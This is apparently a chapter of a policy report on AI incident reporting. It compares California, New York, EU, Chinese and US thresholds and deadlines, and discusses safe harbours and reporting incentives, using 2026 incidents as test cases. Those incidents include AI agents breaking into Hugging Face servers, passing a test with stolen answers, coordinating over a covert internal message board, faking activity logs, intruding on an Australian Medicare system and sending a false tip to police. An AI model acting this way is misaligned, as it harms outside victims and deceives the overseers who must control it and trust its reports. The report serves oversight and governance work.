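An office with all of those powers will still learn little if its reporting threshold, the legal test for which events a company must report, is too high. California's threshold was too high in 2026. On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at the state's Office of Emergency Services, told legislators that OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face "did not meet the threshold", according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. The same break-in was reportable in the European Union. The difference comes from a few words in each law, which are easiest to find by applying every test to this one event.

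### Duties in force in December 2026

California, the EU and China have binding reporting duties today. New York's begin in January 2027, and Illinois's begin later. The US federal agencies' definitions are voluntary.

| Regime | Who reports | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers that use more than 10^26 operations to train a model | "Critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if life is in danger | Office of Emergency Services; police or a safety agency if life is in danger |
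| New York, RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | The same, for models with a link to New York | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | New office in the Department of Financial Services; police or a safety agency if life is in danger |
| Illinois, SB 315 (not yet in force) | Frontier developers | The same | 72 hours; 24 hours if life is in danger | Emergency management agency and attorney general; police or a safety agency if life is in danger |
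| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | "Serious incident" | Act: without undue delay. Code: 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
| China, cybersecurity incident measures | Network operators in China | Cybersecurity incident of "relatively major" grade or above | 1 hour for critical infrastructure, 4 hours for most others | Sector regulator and police, or the provincial cyberspace administration |
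| US agencies' key practices | Organisations that train or evaluate capable agents | Control incident or near miss | None that binds | Federal agencies |

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Maginative's *Gov. Newsom Signs SB 53, Establishing AI Safety Reporting Requirements*. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to a law firm's client alert, *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Law firms disagree about the dates for Illinois's act. Wilson Sonsini dates most of its provisions from 1 January 2027, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) lists incident reporting among the duties that begin a year later. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) gives the reporting deadlines and recipients. The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August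 2025, and the Commission has had the power to enforce them with fines since August 2026. China's measures have applied since 1 November 2025.

### The American states' "critical safety incident"

California, New York and Illinois share one definition. In the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), a critical safety incident is any of the following:

- Someone gains access to a frontier model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results.
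- A "catastrophic risk" comes true and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk". This does not count if it happens in an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour.

A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A fall in share prices does not count as property damage.

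So a foreign intelligence service could steal the weights of the world's most capable model, and the developer would have no duty under this definition to tell the state until somebody got hurt. SB 53's protections for employees who report dangers use a slightly wider definition that also covers thefts of weights that cause only property damage.

A company counts as a frontier developer only if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning. Irregular and Trajectory Labs, the evaluation firms connected with several of the 2026 incidents, would have no duty to report unless they had done so themselves. A frontier developer must report critical safety incidents "pertaining to" its models, which seems to include those in an outside firm's tests, but it can report only the incidents it hears about. Because the threshold is fixed, a very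 capable model trained with less computing power falls outside the law.

SB 53 requires every frontier developer to report incidents, but its civil penalty, at most $1 million per violation, applies only to those with annual revenue above $500 million. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has the same gap, with penalties of up to $3 million for repeat violations. It also exempts accredited universities in New York when they do academic research on AI models, so they would not have to report even a serious laboratory accident during that research.

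### Why California did not count the Hugging Face breach

Nobody was hurt in the breach and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through the elements of that category one by one in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*.

In July, Arnold and Llerena thought it debatable whether the models had deceived OpenAI. The agents had bypassed their restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen answers, but they might only have been using every available means to solve the task, and no public evidence showed that they had tried to hide it. Stronger evidence of deception came in late August, when the outside investigators at METR reported that agents had faked parts of their activity logs. More than two weeks before that report, Snow had told the hearing that the breach fell below the threshold.

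The exemption for evaluations probably does not apply. Mission Local describes SB 53's reporting duty as covering incidents outside evaluations, but the statute exempts evaluations only in the deception category, and only when the test is designed to provoke deception. OpenAI had designed its test to measure hacking ability, not to provoke deception or an attack on another company. SB 53 also does not exempt internal use, and the state's reporting form must include whether an incident was associated with it.

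The obstacle is the requirement that the event demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". Arnold and Llerena consider this the hardest element to satisfy, because a breach with little financial damage and no injuries falls far short of mass casualties. A stricter official could have answered that the agents carried out a cyberattack without human oversight while evading their developer's control. Both are among the three kinds of conduct in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. The law doesn't define "materially" or give a baseline for measuring the increase in risk. When a test is this vague and the company is the first to apply it, the company will usually conclude that it doesn't have to report.

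SB 53 also puts the steps in the wrong order. A developer must settle both whether a model was deceptive and whether an event points to a larger danger before it has any duty to report. Arnold and Llerena point out that officials often need a report before they can answer either question.

Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, believes his earlier bill, SB 1047, which Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the breach. That bill would have given developers 72 hours to report, and its triggers included a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a developer's controls. Both fit what happened at OpenAI. But the event would also have had to "demonstrably" increase the risk of a critical harm, so OpenAI's lawyers could have made much the same argument.

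### The EU's "serious incident"

The EU AI Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of four results:

- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

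The EU's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The act presumes systemic risk in any model whose training took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

The EU definition does not mention cyberattacks, but it is easier to meet than California's because it sets no minimum number of deaths or dollar amount of damage, and an indirect link between the AI and the harm is enough. Hugging Face lost some private data, and EU law treats the protection of personal data as a fundamental right, so the breach could qualify if any of that data was personal.

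The simpler route runs through the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the act. OpenAI has signed it. The code's deadlines run from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved:

- two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a "serious cybersecurity breach", which includes cyberattacks and the theft or escape of model weights
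- 10 days for a death
- 15 days for other serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

An AI agent that breaks into dozens of another company's servers has clearly caused a cybersecurity breach, and a company would struggle to argue that the breach was not serious. The code also covers the theft of model weights, whether or not anyone is hurt.

Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*, conclude that the breach was reportable under the act but that future incidents may not be. Two exemptions in the act could exclude them. The act does not apply to research, testing or development on a model before it reaches the market, although it does cover testing in real-world conditions. Its definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used only for research, development or prototyping before release.

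Under these provisions, a developer has a weak case for not reporting an incident if any of the models involved is on sale in Europe, and a stronger one if none is. Most of the activity at Hugging Face came from an unreleased research model. Regulators can argue that a test stops being internal once its agents run code on someone else's servers, but this is not clear from the act. A legislature copying the EU's definition should exempt research only while its effects stay inside the laboratory.

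### China's cybersecurity measures

China's main reporting duty for this kind of event comes from its general rules on cybersecurity incidents. The rules cover attacks, software flaws and faults that damage a network or its data. They sort incidents into four grades, and operators must report the top three. An incident reaches the lowest of these three, "relatively major", if it exposes the personal information of more than a million people or causes direct losses above 5 million yuan (about $700,000), among other triggers.

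If the same agents had broken into a model-hosting company in Hangzhou, the company would have had to report it only if its losses were large, because the agents took only a limited amount of data. It would then probably have had four hours to report, by far the shortest deadline for an ordinary company in any of these regimes. The developer of the agents would have had even less to report, since the measures concern incidents on an operator's own network and the damage was on someone else's. The duty to report doesn't depend on whether an AI system acted without instructions, and the rules don't cover near misses.

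### The US agencies' voluntary definitions

NIST (technical standards), NSA (signals intelligence) and CISA (civilian cybersecurity) published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* in October 2026. It contains the widest definitions of the group. To count as a control incident, an event must involve "significant uninstructed actions", whether during development, evaluation or use, and the Hugging Face breach meets this definition in full.

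In late May, six weeks before the first agent accessed Hugging Face, a team at OpenAI noticed forbidden internet access. That access was probably also a control incident, but none of the binding laws would have required a report then.

The definition includes "explicit or implicit" policies, so it can cover cases like the false tip to the Philadelphia police. Anthropic had not told the model to avoid submitting forms, but any operator would have expected it not to send a false witness statement. The definition also covers events outside computer security, such as an agent moving physical machinery, contacting outsiders or making payments without authorisation, which are the agencies' own examples.

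A near miss is an event that caused no control incident but presented a "reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk" of one. This definition is vaguer, and reasonable engineers will disagree about what was foreseeable. "Significant" is also vague, and the agencies leave a severity scale to future work. Neither problem matters much in a voluntary scheme, but a law that fined companies for failing to report would need more precise wording.

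OpenAI connected the breach to its own models on 20 July, so the last dates for a first report would have been as follows.

| Test | Was the breach reportable? | Words that decide | Last date |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | No, according to state officials | "materially increased catastrophic risk" | 4 August, had it counted |
| New York, had its act been in force | Probably not | The same | 23 July, had it counted |
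| EU | Yes, according to Bastians and Herbosch | "serious cybersecurity breach", in the code | 25 July |
| China, for a similar victim there | Probably not | The grades for data and financial loss | Within four hours of discovery, had it counted |
| US agencies | Yes, but voluntary | "significant uninstructed actions" | None |

### When the deadline starts

OpenAI told Hugging Face and the public on 21 July, earlier than California, New York or the EU code would have required. The exact start of the reporting period would have mattered more in the other cases.

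California gives a developer 15 days to report a critical safety incident after "discovering" it. A company could argue that it has not discovered an incident until its lawyers and engineers agree that the event meets the definition. New York leaves little room for that argument because its 72 hours start when the company determines that an incident has occurred or learns enough to hold a "reasonable belief" that one has. A long internal review therefore does not postpone the report.

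OpenAI's security team had written up the Australian Medicare intrusion by 12 August, and the company told the Australian government on 10 September. If the intrusion had counted as a critical safety incident, New York's deadline would have been 15 August at the latest. California's would have been 27 August, though a dispute over what counts as discovery could have moved it well into September.

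Neither state law specifies which employees' knowledge counts as the company's. The OpenAI team that saw the forbidden internet access in May did not tell the people who later dealt with the outage. If a company "learns" of an incident only when its legal department does, it can avoid the duty to report through poor internal communication. The law should treat a company as knowing whatever any employee responsible for safety or security knows.

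Neither act requires the developer to tell the victim. If life is in danger, the developer must inform an "appropriate" authority within 24 hours, but the law lets the developer choose which one. An engineer with an urgent warning at midnight may not know whom to contact, and OpenAI's email to Australia went to a public inbox. An office should publish a single phone number that someone answers at any hour, and pass the warning on itself.

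A short deadline makes sense only if the first report can be brief. Both states ask for four things: the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short description, and whether it involved internal use. A developer that learns more later may amend the report but doesn't have to. Arnold and Llerena list details of the Hugging Face case that such a report would omit, including how hard the test environment was to escape, what instructions the models had, whether similar events had happened before, and whether any of the harm was continuing. They would accept slower reporting for many events, including this one, so that engineers can concentrate on stopping the damage. Requiring a brief notice within a day or two and a fuller report after a few weeks would let engineers do that and still warn other potential victims in time.

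### Letting the developer's own safety claims set the threshold

*AI threats to national security can be countered through an incident regime* (Ortega, 2025) proposes that a developer first state why its system is safe, and then report anything that casts doubt on that statement. This approach does not require a list of harms.

1. Before releasing a frontier system to the public, the developer writes a "national security case", a structured argument that the system poses no unacceptable threat. A broad claim, for instance that the system does not make serious cyberattacks easier, rests on narrower ones, such as that it cannot help a technical user with no security training find and exploit flaws in software.
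2. The developer backs each narrow claim with evidence. It might run an experiment in which beginners look for flaws with and without the system's help.
3. After release, any event "which weakens a claim" in the case is an incident.
4. The developer notifies a government agency immediately, and within 24 hours at most.
5. The agency coordinates an emergency response if one is needed.
6. If the agency decides to investigate, it can examine documents, logs and the system itself, then order every relevant developer to correct the weakness.

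Ortega gives a hypothetical example. A developer has admitted that its system can help with cyberattacks but claims that nobody can trick it into bypassing its safeguards. The developer then finds that an attacker has used the system to write convincing fraudulent emails to employees of an electricity grid. The claim about the safeguards now looks doubtful, so the event counts as an incident, although the grid is still running and no one has been harmed. Six hours later the developer telephones the agency, which warns the grid's operator. The agency later finds the trick the attacker used and requires all developers to test their systems against it.

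The proposal borrows from nuclear power, where operators report failures in safety equipment even when no accident is close. In 2024 a power plant in Connecticut had to report that a backup containment structure had not worked for eight hours, although nothing suggested the reactor was in trouble. Ortega contrasts this with the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) definition of a serious AI hazard, which covers events that "could plausibly lead to" serious harm. An engineer who is not an expert on water systems may be unable to judge what could plausibly happen to a treatment plant, but can check whether a claim on a list still looks true.

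The main weakness, which Ortega acknowledges, is that a developer can reduce its reporting by claiming less. He proposes that the agency review each safety case before release and require certain broad claims. But the agency would then in effect be approving the terms on which models go on sale, which is a much larger job than receiving reports. Two developers with identical accidents could also have different reporting duties, and the one with the more careful safety case would have to report more often.

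He also does not say how much an event must weaken a claim before it has to be reported, and this threshold would determine how many reports arrive. People constantly find new ways around AI safeguards, and each one slightly weakens any claim by a developer that its safeguards are robust. If all of them had to be reported, the agency could receive several reports a day that it has no use for.

As written, the proposal applies only to publicly released systems, so it would not have covered what OpenAI's unreleased model did at Hugging Face. Ortega notes that developers could in principle write such cases for internal use too. If OpenAI had been required to claim, before testing, that its agents could not reach the internet, the team that saw them online in late May would have had 24 hours to report it. The team would not have needed to decide whether anyone was in danger of catastrophe. This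 seems the best use of the idea, because a claim about a test environment is specific and easy to prove wrong.

### Broad or narrow thresholds

GovAI wants mandatory reporting to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. The events of 2026 support this, since most of the agents involved were being tested and few of the incidents caused measurable harm. Requiring reports only after deaths or enormous losses would also mainly tell the government about things it would have learned from the news.

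A spokesperson for California's emergency office, however, told Mission Local that the law was not meant to make AI companies report all of their cybersecurity incidents. That limit is reasonable, because AI models often break rules in ways that no government needs to hear about within 72 hours. Arnold and Llerena cite METR's finding that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest test tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web application took a screenshot of a fake version instead.

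The accident at Britain's AI Security Institute gives a rough idea of how many reports to expect. Agents acted on real people outside the test in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8%. At that rate, a developer that made 10,000 similar runs would have about 820 to report. If an official took half a day to check each report, the work would occupy about two people for a year. That workload is manageable for one developer, but OpenAI had billions of past agent runs to search when it found the Medicare intrusion. The institute's test was unusual, so the rate could be far lower or higher elsewhere.

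A company would avoid much of this burden by reporting once for each test, as the institute did, instead of once for each run. Grouping would also fix a gap in the present laws. A comparison of SB 53 with the EU AI Act by Gomez and colleagues, described in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026), found that neither law has a way to combine related incidents that each fall below the threshold, requires near misses to be reported, or lets a case be escalated because the harm would be irreversible. At OpenAI, the improvised message board, the forbidden internet access and the July outage might each have looked too minor to report, but together they would have given an office good reason to contact the company.

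Arnold and Llerena suggest that the law define reportable events broadly when a report takes little work, and narrowly when it takes a lot. Less urgent matters can go into periodic reports that combine or anonymise events. California already has a similar channel, in which large developers send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of their risk assessments. The summaries are due every three months unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. A duty to summarise assessments gives companies a reason to do fewer of them or to do them badly, so Arnold and Llerena want minimum requirements for the assessments.

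Ortega's nuclear comparison suggests a way to write the urgent part. American nuclear rules name events anyone in the control room can recognise, such as the automatic start of an emergency cooling system. A short equivalent list for AI might include an agent entering an outsider's computer system, using credentials nobody gave it, sending a false statement to a person or public body, altering its own logs, or gaining network access its operator had forbidden. Each could require a brief notice within 72 hours, whatever the damage. The list would have covered the Hugging Face breach, the Medicare intrusion and the police tip without anyone having to decide whether a model had been deceptive. It would miss kinds of accident nobody has foreseen, so the office also needs the power to add to the list, and a general near-miss category for the quarterly reports.

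Handling more reports takes more money as well as more time. New York will divide its new office's expenses proportionally among the large developers, so more reports need not cost taxpayers more.

### Duties borrowed from other laws

Most countries will not start with a law written for AI. Schwab and colleagues examined 19 countries and the EU, which they call middle powers because none hosts a frontier developer. They looked for duties covering general-purpose AI in four areas, including serious incident reporting. Sixteen of the 20 had provisions in at least three areas, but only 22% of all the provisions were in binding law.

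The reporting duties mostly use channels that governments built for other purposes, and they keep the original conditions for when a report is required. They apply to companies that the older laws already covered, such as online platforms, financial firms or businesses that use an AI product, and rarely to the company that built the model. Four in five of the public bodies involved received their mandates before general-purpose AI became a concern. The study excludes China because it has its own frontier developers, but China's cybersecurity measures follow the same pattern.

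A reporting law can fail to cover an AI incident. Australia's privacy law requires an organisation to report a data breach if someone gains access to personal information without permission and serious harm is likely. In the Medicare case, the government did not believe that the agent had reached any personal information, so the requirement would not have applied. Even if it had, OpenAI, which noticed the intrusion, would not have had to report it, because the duty would have fallen on Services Australia, which had not noticed it.

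A borrowed duty can still be useful because the staff, forms and legal basis are already in place, and companies know how to comply with it. A government that borrows one should also require reports when agents act outside their limits, and place the duty on whoever operates the agent, including foreign developers. Otherwise the office will hear about data breaches and power cuts that happen to involve AI, but miss the kinds of event that prompted its creation.

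### Changes under discussion

The Australian government plans to make AI incident reporting compulsory after a rapid review prompted by the Medicare intrusion, and is also considering changes to criminal law. The intrusion is a good test for any definition of a reportable incident. The agent took some non-public statistics and did little damage, so a threshold based on serious harm would exclude the incident that led to the review.

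OpenAI wants California to toughen its AI law, SB 53. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of the summer's escapes, including those at Anthropic and Meta, triggered the law. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, told the August hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with it. CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that the governor responded in September with an order for new safety rules that revived parts of the bill he had vetoed.

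The state's emergency office cannot easily fix the threshold itself. The only rules SB 53 expressly lets it make are for accepting federal reporting standards in place of the state's. Another department must review several of the law's definitions every year, including "frontier model" and "frontier developer", but not "critical safety incident". New York's office has more freedom, because the RAISE Act lets it consider additional reporting requirements, including for information that emerges after an incident. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues (2026) write in *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment study of how to implement SB 53, that California will need to ensure that enough information about serious incidents reaches the government.

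Representative Moran's proposal in Congress is still a draft bill, and the United States has no comprehensive federal AI law. But California and New York can already let developers follow a federal law, regulation or guidance document if its reporting standards are at least roughly as strict as the state's. A developer that opts in and then fails to meet the federal standard breaks state law, so even voluntary federal guidance could become binding. California would not require a developer that opts in to report to the state as well, but New York would still require a copy of every incident report at the same time as the federal government received it.

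## Getting labs and research institutes to report

Often only the company involved knows that a reportable event has happened, so an AI incident office depends on that company's honesty even where reporting is compulsory. Good forms and a staffed phone line make reporting quick, but whether a company tells the whole truth depends more on what it expects to happen after it reports.

### The first notice and the full report

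An engineer should be able to write the first notice in about ten minutes. The US government already requires a quick first notice when someone breaks into its own computers. *An Argument for Hybrid AI Incident Reporting*, a CSET paper (Dixon and Frase, 2024), describes the system. Civilian federal agencies have one hour to alert CISA, and the guidelines moved root-cause analysis to the end of the process so that response teams would hear sooner. OpenAI, by contrast, investigated the Medicare intrusion before reporting it.

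The full report can come some weeks later. Developers that follow the October guidance from NIST, NSA and CISA will already have most of it. According to Hoefer, the guidance calls on them to preserve evidence, reconstruct what the agents did, look for root causes and write an after-action report. An office can accept the after-action report so that the company doesn't have to write a second one.

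A workable pair of forms might look like this.

| Field | First notice | Full report |
|---|---|---|
| Event | Two or three sentences, with any known dates | Timeline of the agents' actions, with logs |
| System | Model name, and whether it is on sale | Exact version, tools, instructions, and any safeguards switched off |
| Cause | Uninstructed action or misuse by a person, if known | Technical and organisational causes, and earlier warning signs |
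| People affected | Outside organisations involved, and whether each of them knows | Harm done, and harm that nearly happened |
| Status | Whether the agents are still running | Changes made, and evidence that they work |
| Contact | Someone who can answer at any hour | The person responsible for the changes |

The question about whether each victim knows about the incident might have led Anthropic to tell the Philadelphia police sooner, and the answer to the question about earlier warning signs would have included the OpenAI agents' message board.

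Most of these fields should be optional. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a proposal published by the Federation of American Scientists, recommends forms that accept as much information as possible while requiring as little as possible. A company then has less reason to fear leaking something sensitive and spends less time on the form.

Protecting privacy can make incident reports less useful. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026), a paper on security incidents involving AI agents, favours fixed categories over free text, because a narrative can identify the people and companies in it. Each category has to be broad enough to contain a fair number of reports, but an investigator would learn almost nothing from a category such as "unauthorised access" about why OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An office can collect both, publish the categories and keep the narrative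 confidential. The paper suggests different levels of detail for public release, reproducing an incident and use in court.

The reporting channel must be encrypted and must work even when the company's own network is involved in the incident. OpenAI's models had used an internal software repository as a message board, and a developer facing a similar incident can't be sure that its agents won't read a report drafted on the same network. The office should therefore accept first notices by telephone and from devices outside the company's network. It should also send back a timestamped receipt so the company can later prove that it reported promptly.

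### Staff, outside researchers and the public

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), by Kevin Wei and Lennart Heim, includes users, victims and anyone else who knows about an incident as possible reporters, alongside companies. These groups need different things from the office.

Employees who report against their company's wishes need protection from it. Croxton and colleagues would let contributors give their names only to the staff who receive reports. They also want a legal ban on retaliation by current and former employers, as does Robusto in *Establishing an AI Incident Reporting Database*, a memo from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. By 2024, OpenAI had reportedly used restrictive agreements to stop departing staff from criticising it. Even if the office withholds a name, it can expose its source by asking the company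 about a failed test that only four people knew about.

Croxton and colleagues also suggest protecting organisations from retribution when they disclose voluntarily, but not when a whistleblower exposes them. That seems right, because a company shouldn't get credit for a report it tried to prevent.

Outside researchers, like those who used public archives to find the attempted attacks on US and Canadian government sites, mainly need a technical contact who can receive large files. They usually can't tell whether the company has already reported an event, so the office should encourage them to report it anyway.

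Members of the public will send many more duplicates. The AI Incident Database, a volunteer-run collection based on media reports, held 2,813 reports about 547 incidents in September 2023, or about five per incident, according to Dixon and Frase. Public reports can still be valuable. The US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), uses complaints that drivers submit through its website to open defect investigations and start recalls. An AI office should not require people to know that an AI system was involved, because they may not be able to tell, as when the Philadelphia police did not know that one had written to them.

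### Compulsory, voluntary and hybrid reporting

New York hospitals have reported far more adverse events under a compulsory system than under a voluntary one. The state's compulsory system recorded 11,028 adverse events between 1998 and 2003. Over a similar period, a national voluntary system run by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals, received 176 reports from New York.

Dixon and Frase take this gap of more than 60 to one as a sign that voluntary systems miss many incidents. They are probably right, but the ratio exaggerates the difference. The Joint Commission asks for reports of events that cause death, permanent harm or severe temporary harm, while New York may have been counting many milder ones.

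Their figures for cars have a similar problem. NHTSA investigated 42 crashes that probably involved driver-assistance systems between 2016 and 2021. It then ordered manufacturers to report such crashes, and recorded 522 from July 2021 to May 2023. The two figures are hard to compare because the first covers investigations rather than reports, and more of these cars were on the road by 2023. Still, mandatory reporting gives manufacturers much less discretion to withhold information about crashes.

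Mandatory reporting can also make clear what companies are allowed to share. Dixon and Frase write that under earlier voluntary arrangements for cybersecurity, organisations were unsure which information they could share and whether sharing it was legal. The US Congress has since moved towards mandatory reporting, passing a law in 2022 that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report cyber incidents.

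Croxton and colleagues nevertheless propose a voluntary hub for AI, probably at NIST. They reason that companies would trust NIST because it works closely with them and doesn't regulate them. Contributors who let the hub share redacted versions of their reports could get earlier or fuller access to other contributors' reports. The hub would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year, whereas Congress gave the 2022 cybersecurity law's compulsory programme $73.9 million in a single year.

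Robusto makes nearly the same proposal and stresses that Congress should write the confidentiality rules into law. A company could not rely much on a promise from officials if later officials could withdraw it.

Data exchange is the best part of this plan, because a developer that learns how a rival's test network failed can check its own. But it works only if the important companies join. A developer with a serious accident to hide could stay out of the hub and lose only access to others' reports.

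Companies including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI already have a voluntary agreement to share information on vulnerabilities, threats involving unauthorised access to their models, and worrying capabilities, according to the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates developers on safety. The institute found it unclear how exactly the companies use the agreement. The categories also fit attacks on models better than attacks by models, which were the main problem in 2026.

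Dixon and Frase propose a hybrid system in which organisations would have to report certain incidents and could choose to report others, while the public could report through a separate channel. One national framework would set the minimum information for every report, and agencies could adapt it to their sectors. Without common data fields, nobody could combine the reports, as the country's patchwork of hospital reporting systems shows.

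The hardest question for a hybrid system is whether reporting near misses should be mandatory or voluntary. The Frontier Model Forum (2026), the developers' association, argues that voluntary channels suit near misses better, and that overly broad duties could discourage companies from sharing early warnings. The Forum has an interest in narrow duties, but requiring lawyers to certify every anomaly probably would slow engineers down. A law could require reports only of near misses that engineers can recognise at once, such as a model accessing the internet without permission, and leave the rest voluntary.

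### Why a company might stay silent

A company that discovers an incident has to compare the cost of reporting with the risk of getting caught. The numbers below are invented.

Suppose a developer's AI agent has broken into another company's server and only the developer knows. Reporting the incident will cost the developer $20 million: $5 million in staff time, legal fees and lost business, and a $15 million fine for the bad security that allowed the break-in. If the developer hides the incident, it thinks there is a 20% chance that somebody will find out. It would then face the same $20 million cost plus a $40 million penalty for concealment.

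Silence therefore costs an average of 20% × $60 million, or $12 million. That is less than $20 million, so a company that considers only money will stay silent. In general, it will report only if:

cost of reporting < chance of discovery × total cost if discovered

A *safe harbour* promises reduced penalties, or none, to those who report promptly and candidly, so an organisation can expect to lose less by reporting an incident. A heavier penalty for concealment increases what it can expect to lose by hiding one.

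| Policy | Cost of reporting | Average cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | $20m | 20% × $60m = $12m | Silence |
| Safe harbour cancels the fine | $5m | 20% × $60m = $12m | Reporting |
| Safe harbour halves the fine | $12.5m | 20% × $60m = $12m | Silence, just |
| Concealment penalty rises to $100m | $20m | 20% × $120m = $24m | Reporting |
| Fine halved, concealment penalty of $60m | $12.5m | 20% × $80m = $16m | Reporting |
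| Chance of discovery doubles | $20m | 40% × $60m = $24m | Reporting |

Even a full safe harbour may not be enough to make a company report. If the chance of discovery is only 5%, silence costs $3 million on average, while reporting costs $5 million even when the government cancels the whole fine, so the company will stay silent. A weak penalty for concealment has the same effect. California's maximum is $1 million per violation. If that replaced the $40 million in the example, silence would cost $4.2 million on average, still less than reporting.

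Real companies don't decide quite like this. They can't know the chance of discovery, and some of their staff will want to do the right thing or will talk to a journalist. Anthropic voluntarily disclosed its visa applications, although the State Department had apparently not noticed them. Worries about exposing intellectual property can also lead to under-reporting, as *Beyond Predictable Paths* warns.

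Heavy penalties for concealment can also discourage companies from looking for incidents, because a company can't conceal something it doesn't know about. OpenAI found the Medicare intrusion by searching a billion old agent runs, and a general counsel worried about penalties might prefer that nobody do such a search.

### Aviation's confidential reports

The usual model for a safe harbour is the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS), which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, cabin crew, mechanics and others use it to report unsafe events and hazards. NASA has no power to punish them, and it removes their names before sharing their reports.

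The FAA also offers reporters some protection if it learns of a violation in another way. It can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet all of its conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent.
- It did not involve a crime or an accident, or show that the person was unqualified.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
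- The person can prove that they sent NASA a report within 10 days of the event, or of when they learned or should have learned about it.

A pilot who flies at the wrong altitude by mistake has good reason to report it to NASA the same evening, because reporting gives protection that a pilot who did it deliberately would not get.

Anthropic's notice to the Philadelphia police might just have met a similar deadline. OpenAI's email to Australia would have missed it by weeks.

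AI offices can't copy ASRS unchanged, though. It protects individuals, who worry about their licences, whereas an AI office mostly needs reports from companies, which worry about regulators and lawsuits. Removing names also protects reporters' identities much better when there are hundreds of thousands of pilots. Anyone in the industry could guess which of a handful of frontier developers had reported an unreleased model with an unusual ability. ASRS also gives no protection for accidents, so it is a better model for reporting near misses than for reporting events like the break-in at Hugging Face.

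The FAA's separate disclosure programme for airlines and other companies is a closer parallel. A company can avoid a fine if it reports an inadvertent violation before the FAA finds out, stops it immediately and makes a permanent fix that the FAA accepts.

Compulsory reports can also be treated confidentially. *Beyond Predictable Paths* points to the EU's Regulation 376/2014 on aviation, which combines compulsory and voluntary reporting with the removal of names and a "just culture", in which people are not punished for honest mistakes. The protection does not cover wilful misconduct or severe disregard of an obvious risk. The paper suggests a similar approach for reports under the EU AI Act.

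India has chosen to keep penalties out of its national AI incident database. That should make organisations more willing to report if they fear being punished by the people running the database. It would help less if another regulator or a court could obtain and use the report, so a country that copies India should also restrict what the database's staff can pass on.

### Washington's change of position

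Within five weeks, the United States tried both threatening companies and offering them relief. The Super Intelligence Force hinted at unspecified consequences when it warned companies on 9 October. *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, thought existing liability law would work better than new rules. But legal experts doubted that existing law was strong enough, and few precedents establish whether the developer or the user of an agent should pay for the damage the agent causes.

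At a private White House meeting on 12 November, the task force took almost the opposite position. According to an unnamed official whose account IT之家 published, its leaders told federal agencies that their criteria for taking action over cybersecurity incidents might be out of date and could discourage companies from sharing critical information. They urged the agencies to cap regulatory liability for at least the next 12 months.

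*IA : les États-Unis veulent laisser les modèles jouer en paix* (2026), from the French technology site LeMagIT, describes the policy as encouraging regulators not to crack down on AI companies whose models carry out cyberattacks. That is a harsh reading, but the official's account doesn't mention a reporting deadline, a duty to repair the fault or an exception for recklessness. A cap that applies whether or not a company reports would not encourage reporting, because it would protect companies that get caught as well as those that come forward.

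Companies also can't rely on the cap yet, because the task force can't make the agencies comply. Its request doesn't bind state attorneys general, private plaintiffs or the European Commission. A company that reports in month 11 may also face an investigation that outlasts the cap.

*Trump AI task force targets AI-powered cyberattack reporting* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the November meeting also discussed how to get critical sectors to report attacks that use AI, and that the American law on sharing cybersecurity information was due to expire in December. That law shields companies from some lawsuits over the information they share. Congress could do more for reporting by renewing the law than the task force can by asking agencies to be lenient.

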